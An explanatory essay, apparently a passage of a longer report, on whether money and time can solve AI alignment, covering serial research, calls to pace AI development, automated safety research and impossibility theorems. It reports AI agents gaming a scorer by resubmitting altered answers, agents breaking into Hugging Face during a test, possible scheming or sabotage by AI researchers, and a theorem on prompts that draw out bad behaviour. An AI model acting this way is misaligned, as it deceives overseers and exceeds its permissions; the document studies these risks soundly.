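Extra people could still help with serial work by trying more approaches at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each approach takes ten years and has a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others. Ten approaches give a 40 percent chance that at least one works, and fifty give 92 percent. More funding would therefore raise the chance of success, but any success would still take ten years. These figures are also too optimistic, because researchers who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so their approaches are not fully independent.

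### The reply from empirical research

One commenter on Soares's post objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineering work can be split among people well enough for technology to advance quickly in wartime. Another commenter replied that alignment is far from a well-specified engineering problem, but that once somebody works out how to do it, an enormous number of engineers could help. If so, money would be of limited use for a long time and then suddenly become very useful.

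Much current research looks more like engineering than Soares's examples do. One team can deliberately train a model to misbehave while another tests ways to detect the misbehavior and a third examines the model's internal workings. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study. Hubinger, quoted in Transformer, writes that they give researchers "a testing ground for iteration". The teams don't have to wait for a general theory of minds, and they can drop a method that fails and try another.

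Recent history also gives some support to this reply, because a change in how companies trained their systems at least partly solved a problem that had seemed to need a conceptual breakthrough. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. Companies then trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models picked up much of that understanding along the way. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025, thinks alignment is much easier than people expected, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from it.

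However, a model can understand human values without acting on them. The change also came from capabilities research, so it is little evidence of how fast safety researchers could have achieved it themselves. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Almost all the evidence for dividing the work among teams comes from models that people can still check.

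A commenter on Soares's post suggested that a comprehensive theory of alignment may be unnecessary. Developers might get by with practical methods that work for present models and that they extend for each more capable generation. This would suit a large field, since many people can improve such methods at once. But the methods would have to be ready before each generation arrived, and the commenter thought developers would probably have to agree not to build anything they could not yet align.

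It is also hard to know in advance which work is serial. Another commenter pointed out that Soares's advice to favour serial work is most useful to someone who already knows where to assign people, and that researchers may learn where to assign them only from work that divides easily. Many teams can work on interpretability, for instance, but somebody first had to find a workable way to study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

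### Experiments that have to wait

Empirical work has serial steps too. Trammell notes that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. With more computers, researchers can do more runs at once, but they need faster chips or other technical advances to shorten each run. When they need the result of one run to design the next, progress depends more on how many rounds of runs they can complete in sequence than on the total number of runs.

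By Leike's figures, a round of alignment training at OpenAI took nine months early on and three months later. In five years, a team would complete roughly six rounds at the early pace and twenty at the later one. Reusable data and code made the later rounds faster, so spending on better tools can save some calendar time even where extra staff cannot.

Some experiments cannot start until a more capable model exists. A commenter on Soares's post gives an example from image recognition. Researchers can make little sense of the patterns detected by a small network trained to read handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those detected by a much deeper network trained on a large collection of photographs. A researcher with only the small network might have worked carefully for years and concluded that interpretability was hopeless.

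Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei considers the letter premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. Amodei compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

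The time that counts for this kind of research is the period between the first model worth studying and the first one too dangerous to study safely. Soares expects it to last a handful of years at most. One of his readers considered a similar period, from when people understand the basic shape of AGI until strong superintelligence, and estimated that each doubling of its length would be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the whole future. Another replied that this period might well be negative, since companies could build superintelligence before anyone understands how it works.

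### Slowing AI development to buy time

If safety researchers cannot work fast enough, developers could give them more time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He believes that if this gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

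Amodei asks companies first to give outside evaluators employee-like access, then to agree on common standards and limits within democratic countries, and finally to seek coordination between governments worldwide. He does not want companies to stop training models.

The value of those two years differs greatly between the two models of parallel work. Suppose that dangerous systems are five years away and that the safety task would take the field 20 years at its present size. If λ is 0.5, the field needs 16 times as many people to finish in time, and delaying those systems by two years cuts this to about eight times. If 30 percent of the task is serial, no number of people can meet the five-year deadline, but 14 times as many people could finish in seven years. And if Soares is right about pieces that take 25 years, an extra year or two achieves almost nothing unless those pieces are nearly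 finished.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks one or two years would not be enough. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on people's choices and that good choices can make it very small. Lifland replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it probably also requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

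Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Much of this disagreement is about what the time is meant to achieve. Amodei claimed in September that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland is asking how long it would take to be highly confident of aligning superintelligence, so both could be right.

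Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will exists to carry them out. The more governments and companies are prepared to do, the more time researchers have before someone builds a dangerous system. His 7 percent estimate of existential risk applies near the favourable end of this range, where there is international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Because that scenario includes both extra time and extra money, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from each. Time and money also make each other more useful, since a large field can use a delay better than a small one, and even a large field may need the delay to finish work that must be done in sequence.

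*The current bottleneck is political will* argues that a lack of research ideas cannot be what holds safety back, because developers and governments do not yet apply basic best practices. This is a good reason to press for adoption of existing methods, but a weaker reason to think that research has everything it needs, since the methods people neglect today may not work on systems they cannot check.

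Political support for a slowdown is hard to buy. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which limits how long a delay he can accept without China's agreement.

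Slowing AI development would also delay its medical benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a delay of an extra year or two would mean that some patients die before a cure arrives. A safety budget that counts only salaries and compute would omit this harm.

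### Does a pause delay safety research too?

If some experiments need stronger models, a pause in AI development will delay those experiments too. In the extreme case, developers stop for five years, researchers run out of useful things to learn from the existing models, and the most important work begins only when development resumes. The pause would then have given researchers little extra time for that work.

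This objection is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He runs a company that sells such models, but his claim is consistent with the amount of research people now do on them. The objection also does not apply to the theoretical work Soares has in mind, which can continue without any new model.

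Some capabilities researchers go further and say that they should build powerful AI quickly so that safety researchers have a real artificial mind to study, then stop just before it becomes dangerous. Soares doubts that much time would be left by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, companies guard their secrets badly, and excited people persuade themselves to carry on.

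A planned slowdown has to balance these dangers. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing only when AI systems are capable enough for people to hand over much of the work to them. Researchers would then have the most informative models to study during the pause, but getting to that point probably carries a substantial risk that AI systems take control. Developers could instead pause earlier, when they might no longer be able to control the next generation. One of the roadmap's scenarios involves accepting some risk of losing control in the early stages to save more of the available time for making the handover safe.

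## What happens to the cost if AI systems do the research?

Some people plan to hand alignment work over to automated safety research, which AI systems carry out largely by themselves under human direction. This already happens on a small scale. Salaries for devising and running experiments matter less than they do for a human team, and developers instead pay for the compute each attempt uses and for people to evaluate the results.

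### Compute, checking and the success rate

Let c be the compute cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the share of attempts that succeed. The average cost of one accepted result is then

(c + v) / p.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give prices of roughly $4 per hour in model fees for an AI agent and $150 per hour for a human researcher. Suppose an agent works for ten hours on each attempt, an expert takes two hours to check it, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. These three numbers are invented. At the paper's hourly rates, compute costs $40 per attempt and checking costs $300, so an accepted result costs $6,800, and checking makes up 88 percent of that. Free compute would lower the cost only to $6,000, while halving the checking time would lower it to $3,800.

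An automatic test would save much more. If it rejected the 19 failures at almost no cost, the expert would check only the success, and the price would fall to $1,100. Someone has to build the test first, which makes sense when it can be used for many attempts.

The formula counts accepted results, and some of those may be wrong. If a fifth of them are, each correct result costs 25 percent more. A wrong result does greater harm if it leads a developer to release a dangerous system.

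### Research with an automatic score

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran several experiments of this kind in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, retrains models to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias.

A month later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of the scalable oversight problem. A weak model judged which of two chat replies people would prefer, and the agents had to find a way to train a stronger model on those flawed judgements. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than the weak one, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in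 five days and 800 combined hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in compute and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

If both researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, at $150 an hour, their time was worth $16,800. By this rough calculation, the agents got a far better score at about the same cost. The agents also had more freedom, since the researchers only tuned existing methods.

The gains were less impressive elsewhere. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the agents' best method, and another method that worked on mathematics failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production equipment, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. For example, they changed one answer, resubmitted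 the whole set, and worked out from the new score which answer was right.

Wen and colleagues still spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They think the main bottleneck is now designing tests that agents can work towards without exploiting the tests' quirks.

In August, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to ten common faults. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open-weight model and sharing the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, the kind of chip that AI developers use. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions. A hidden test then checked whether the improvement held in a different setting.

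| Fault | What the model does wrong | Setting of the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback from the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it processes | Agents using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Unseen games |
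| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it holds to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information wrongly | Cases under European privacy law |
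| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

The agents worked to raise their scores on three to five visible tests per fault. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

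The overall score was the geometric mean of the test results, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests gives 40 percent, whereas the ordinary average would be 57, and a test with no improvement reduces the whole score to zero. Methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions were disqualified, but a method could still pass with a drop of about 11 percentage points. The reported methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases.

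Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. The best method for each fault also improved the model's score on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then put into practice. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

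The agents had the advantage of trying about 150 methods per fault and learning from each result, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best result is also partly luck, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Because the humans had only one attempt, Anthropic treats the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies might have developed stronger ideas with more time and resources.

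The agents were cheap. At $4 an hour each, running five of them for the full 48 hours would cost at most $960 in model fees, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. The $960 excludes GPUs and the labour of choosing and inspecting the tests, so the $4 rate is not comparable with the $22 an hour in April, which included the compute for training.

In 30 further runs, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, every run began with a survey of published research, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, so even the agents that chose their own direction relied on human ideas.

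### Research without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that had no set metric to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the nature of the data given to a tabular model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate GPU budget to produce a publishable paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

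The agents did all the engineering, including repairing failing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the graders' early ideas, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The set-up's AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

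Papers like these are also expensive to check, because experts needed days to grade them. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400 per paper, about twice what each agent spent on model fees. If one in ten papers succeeded, each success would cost about $35,000 in model fees and grading, excluding GPUs.

Two papers are too few to estimate that success rate. If half of all attempts succeeded, two attempts would still both fail a quarter of the time. But the faults seem to be more than bad luck, because a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They released the reviews so that others could judge, and plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

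### How much of the field has a score?

Tasks with an automatic score are the easiest to automate, which is partly why researchers choose them for these experiments. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that most alignment research today does not have outcomes that a test can grade. Chen and colleagues picked faults with public benchmarks and left out problems such as scalable oversight. Their agents would have no score to work towards if nobody had discovered the fault or learned to measure it.

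Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days. A three-day trial takes 144 times as long as a half-hour one, so a team could no longer try 150 methods in a weekend. Capabilities researchers often get faster feedback, so Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment could fall behind.

A score also doesn't determine which question to study. Kirgis and colleagues point out that research requires deciding which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle them and when to give up on an approach. They do not know how much of AI development depends on such decisions, and nobody seems to have measured this for safety research either.

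The share of spending that goes on work with a score limits how far automation can reduce the total cost. If that share is half, and automation makes the scored work ten times cheaper, the total falls by 45 percent. Even if the scored work became free, the total would fall by only 50 percent. Automation would still let experienced researchers, who are in short supply, spend more time on vaguer problems.

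### Using each generation of AI to align the next

The boldest plan for automated research is to have AI systems align their own successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how this might work. Developers build agents that can do experimental safety work and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). The agents then help people study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the new agents help assess the generation after them. People delegate more at each step, and hand over the main responsibility once agents do every part of the work better than people can.

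In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defends a version of this plan that, like Leike's, starts with building a trustworthy automated alignment researcher. He argues that this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore build the researcher too, and would then have fast, plentiful help with the rest of the work. People who could not build the superintelligence unaided might be able to with that help.

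Chen and colleagues tested one step of the plan on a small scale. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure. The efficiency comparison favors Sonnet 5, which had to deal with only ten faults.

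A long series of handovers is riskier than any one of them. If each safety estimate had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only 60 percent of the time.

### Can people trust the helper?

A scheming AI could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Having AI systems do the research depends on the first ones being honest, but people want their help partly because they do not know how to guarantee honesty in more capable systems.

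Carlsmith replies that the first AIs able to do this work may not be schemers. An AI can carry out a limited experiment without long-term goals of its own, and in 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during a test, but an agent can break rules without following a hidden long-term plan. If the first capable systems are schemers, he thinks developers might detect this and train it away with help from weaker AIs.

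As a last resort, they could use a schemer for work they can check thoroughly, while blocking its chances to do harm. Carlsmith says this option "should scare us" and wants it to be temporary. It would also be expensive, because reviewers who suspect sabotage have to examine far more of the work than the sample they would check for honest mistakes. This raises v in the cost formula.

### Errors that nobody notices

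*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that even if AI agents aren't scheming, automating the research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a dangerous system is safe. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

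Combining evidence is another source of error. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 if the tests are independent, but still 20 percent if they share the same blind spot. Agents built on the same model and training data are likely to share blind spots, so an assessor who treats their results as independent will be far too confident. In most sciences, later experiments expose such a mistake, but here it may not be discovered until the system has been released.

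Carlsmith agrees that purely conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, is hard to evaluate. He suggests starting with experiments, which make up much of alignment research and which he thinks people can judge about as well as they judge work in biology or physics. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. For instance, they might hide recent results in string theory from an AI and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

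The two rejected papers were experimental research, the kind Carlsmith hopes to automate first, and the agents could not yet do it well. But the graders recognised that the work was bad, which supports his view that people can judge research of this kind if they have the time.

His reply is weaker on the decision to trust the first automated researchers. He accepts that someone must combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do it without major conceptual advances, but most of the experiments he proposes would come after the decision, so they cannot establish this in time.

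### Faster safety research and faster capabilities

An AI agent that can run alignment experiments can usually run capabilities experiments too. Suppose safety research and the development of dangerous systems would each take ten years at the human pace. If AI makes both five times as fast, each takes two years and they still finish together. But if AI makes safety research only twice as fast while capabilities research is still five times as fast, dangerous systems arrive three years before the safety work is done. AI could therefore make research much cheaper and also make the shortage of time worse.

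Carlsmith thinks automating safety research is less dangerous than leaving it to people while AI systems speed up capabilities. Companies already spend enormous sums on capabilities, so he expects safety researchers to add comparatively little to that progress. Safety researchers can also focus on using AI labour for safety once it exists, without helping it arrive sooner.

That reply works better for independent researchers than for the leading companies, which decide how much of their compute each kind of research gets. Carlsmith accepts that companies might use the plan as an excuse to keep developing dangerous systems. He also thinks the plan could fail for lack of compute, staff or time even if the automated researchers are good, and that developers would still have to hold back capabilities during the work.

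## Could the problem be unsolvable at any price?

More researchers, human or AI, help only if there is a solution to find. People who call AI safety impossible may mean any of three things. Logic might rule out safe advanced AI, as it rules out a largest prime number. Safe AI might be possible in principle but too hard for people who get only one attempt. Or it might depend on an idea that more money would do little to bring closer. Only the first strictly means that no finite sum is enough, but the other two can be just as bad for a funder with a deadline.

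### Programs that no checker can judge

The best-known impossibility results come from computability theory, the study of what computers can work out in principle. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds one to a number.

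The same reasoning applies to safety. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first and does something harmful if it stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct counterexample, an AI system that contains a copy of its own checker and runs it on itself. The system misbehaves if the checker labels it "aligned" and behaves well if the checker labels it "misaligned", so the checker is wrong about that system either way.

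Rice's theorem holds under these conditions:

- The checker has to handle every possible program, including programs written to defeat it.
- It must always give an answer, and the answer must always be right.
- The question is about what a program does, not how it is written. A checker can easily count a program's lines.
- Some programs have the property in question and others lack it.
- Programs can use unlimited time and memory.

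Developers can do without several of these. For example, a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a verdict, and a developer can refuse to release any system that it doesn't clear.

### A small program that is provably safe

Suppose that a neural network nobody understands controls a pump that delivers a drug, and that more than 10 millilitres an hour is dangerous. Let f(x) be the hourly dose the network requests when the sensors read x. The pump delivers

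d(x) = min(max(f(x), 0), 10).

This replaces any negative request with 0 and any request above 10 with 10. If the network produces no output within a second, the pump delivers nothing. The dose therefore stays between 0 and 10 whatever the network does. The proof takes one line and covers every possible input. The pump is an invented example, but Melo and colleagues use the same method to keep an image classifier's confidence score between 0 and 1.

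Rice's theorem implies that every checker misjudges some program or never finishes judging it, but this doesn't mean that a particular program can't be checked. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also warns against reading the theorem as a claim about each particular case. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts already proved safe rather than try to verify an arbitrary finished system.

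They also describe a more general version of the pump's limiter, in which a "judge" program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs always pass the judge's test, provided that the AI always finishes running and a computer can carry out the test.

The guarantee covers only what the judge checks. The pump will never deliver more than 10 millilitres, but it might deliver nothing to a patient who needs 8. Nobody knows how to write a judge that detects every harmful action by an AI running a company, and a judge that rejected everything would make the AI useless. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. This difficulty does not come from Rice's theorem.

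### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a program could check every input a system might receive. A network that reads 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has 2^1000 possible inputs, or roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. Checking them all would cost a finite amount, but more than anyone could ever pay.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the check may be too large to be practical. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems at once.

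His larger claim is that no general procedure can tell in advance whether a safe AI that rewrites its own code will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe, and he calls such a system narrow, not general. He thinks supervision by another AI doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would itself need checking, and so on without end.

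Gumbau Mezquita's proof assumes a method of rewriting code that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Developers can try to choose a method that never does this. If the pump can retrain its network any number of times but cannot alter the limiter, every version keeps the dose below 10 millilitres even as its behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita would call this a sacrifice of generality, so his conclusion depends partly on what counts as general. He also accepts that a self-modifying system may be safe even if no algorithm can certify that it will stay safe.

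### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case that nobody can fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he objects that safety researchers assume their problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally check this before investing in a search for a solution. He illustrates four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

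| Kind of control | What the car does | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even on a motorway | Orders can be dangerous or contradictory |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place | Trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop | The same trade-off |
| Delegated | Drives to the gym unasked, because the passenger needs exercise | The AI is in charge |

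His proof that explicit control is impossible relies on a paradox. Someone orders the AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order.

This proves very little, because people direct employees successfully even though no employee could carry out that order either. A year later, he and Brcic conceded much of this point in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists the proof as holding under "degenerate conditions" and notes that the same reasoning would rule out control over other people, and even self-control.

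The objection to delegated control is better, because an AI that makes every decision leaves people without power even if it treats them well. Whether this counts as failure depends on how we define solving the problem. Carlsmith's standard is about AI systems that take over against their designers' intentions, so a deliberate handover might meet it but fail Yampolskiy's.

Yampolskiy also requires 100 percent certainty. He argues that partial safety is meaningless when humanity's existence is at stake, and he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that developers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses and can make advanced AI safer. Small risks do add up, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year becomes a 63 percent chance over 1,000 years. But no budget could make a bridge or a vaccine perfectly safe either. Brcic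 and Yampolskiy conclude that people can get probabilistic guarantees but not complete ones, and they leave open how much is enough.

In an earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argued that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. But they may not need to. People can be sure the pump's next dose won't exceed 10 millilitres without being able to predict the dose.

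The survey also lists results about human values. Arrow's theorem, from the economics of voting, shows that no method of combining people's rankings of the options meets every reasonable requirement. Another result shows that an AI cannot work out what people want from their behaviour without assumptions about how they make decisions. These results rule out some ways of giving an AI its goals. But countries still hold elections and write laws, and an AI that stayed within agreed limits would not need a perfect theory of what everyone wants.

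### Prompts that bring out bad behaviour

One theorem applies directly to language models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P is the probability the model gives to each possible text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities its bad and good parts give, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Alignment training makes α small, but Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone.

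A prompt is evidence about which part is producing the text. As an attacker enters more sentences typical of the bad part, the model gives that part more weight in continuing the text. The proof requires the two parts to remain different enough that each new sentence adds at least β of evidence on average. It also requires that the attacker can write a long enough prompt and that the model doesn't learn from the attack.

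In a simplified version of the calculation, n such sentences multiply the odds of bad behaviour by about e^(βn). The bad part reaches even odds after roughly

n = ln((1 − α) / α) / β

sentences. If β is 1 and α is one in a million, this takes 14 sentences. If further training reduces α to one in a trillion, it takes 28. Making the bad part a million times rarer therefore only doubles the length of the prompt an attacker needs.

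Wolf and colleagues used their method to write prompts that made models from Meta's Llama family misbehave. They prove, under a further assumption, that placing a protective instruction before the user's text doesn't remove the weakness. Generating several answers and choosing the best one doesn't remove it either.

The theorem gives developers a good reason not to rely on training alone. It does not apply if bad behaviour has a probability of exactly zero, or if the developer keeps prompts shorter than an attacker needs. It also does not cover what happens outside the model, such as the monitoring of queries. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that an attacker has to beat a model's refusals only once to get an answer, but must escape detection on every query.

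The probability that no budget would be enough, given these results, depends on the standard of safety. The results prove that no budget can produce a perfect checker for all programs. If the standard is a very low but non-zero chance of catastrophe, they seem to justify a probability of about 1 percent at most, mainly to allow for a relevant theorem that nobody has found yet. The field's lack of success so far is only weak further evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and that early failures reveal little about how hard the problem is.

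### If the first failure is the last

People may fail to solve a problem even if it is solvable in principle. In *AGI ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument that this is likely to happen with alignment. He does not claim that any part of the problem is impossible in principle.

Unlike Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky doesn't ask for perfection. If an AI were powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one, he would accept it as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 percent. He thinks even this is far beyond present methods.

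Developers have to train an AI under safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, because they cannot let it try to kill people and then correct it. But a more intelligent system has new options and perhaps new ways of thinking, so some faults may appear only once it is dangerous. For example, a system too weak to fool its developers has little to gain from trying, so tests on it may reveal little about a system that could succeed. Developers could not improve their method after a failure that killed everyone.

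Researchers can try to produce such faults early, as they do when they deliberately train models to misbehave. Yudkowsky thinks this could help, but only if researchers foresee all the dangerous faults, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still work on much stronger systems.

Barak expects more of what people learn from weak systems to carry over to stronger ones. He thinks future AI will largely be a scaled-up version of present models, with no clear moment when AGI arrives. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, people should survive its failures and learn from them before the next one. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was a serious failure, but people could still investigate it.

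Learning from failures can be slow, though. Barak notes that only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but the death rate per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. He does not think AI developers have that long. They also lack a simple measure of success such as a safe landing.

He also disputes that the first failure must be fatal, because how much harm a hostile system can do depends on how strong everyone else is. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled much of the world 200 years ago, but today other states contain it. Similarly, aligned superintelligences with most of the world's computing power might contain a misaligned one. This would work well against a rare failure, but if all the systems were trained in similar ways and shared a hidden fault, there might be no aligned majority to contain them.

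Small steps also help only if people notice each failure before the next system arrives. One researcher who thinks the problem changes fairly gradually still expects many methods that rely on human judgement to break down abruptly. If so, a company could improve its models by 5 percent at a time and pass the point where its reviewers stop understanding the models' work, without first seeing a failure that gave it reason to stop.

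Yudkowsky thinks the problem has a finite cost in principle, because people could solve it with 100 years and unlimited retries, the way scientists usually solve hard problems. But money cannot buy retries after a fatal failure. Although a long pause would give researchers more time, they would still have to get the first dangerous system right, and he considers that requirement alone a grave threat.

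Someone who accepts his premises can reasonably think it well over 50% likely that no amount of money would be enough to solve the problem before companies build dangerous systems. The argument justifies a much lower probability, perhaps a few percent, that no amount of preparation could ever make a first attempt reliable enough.

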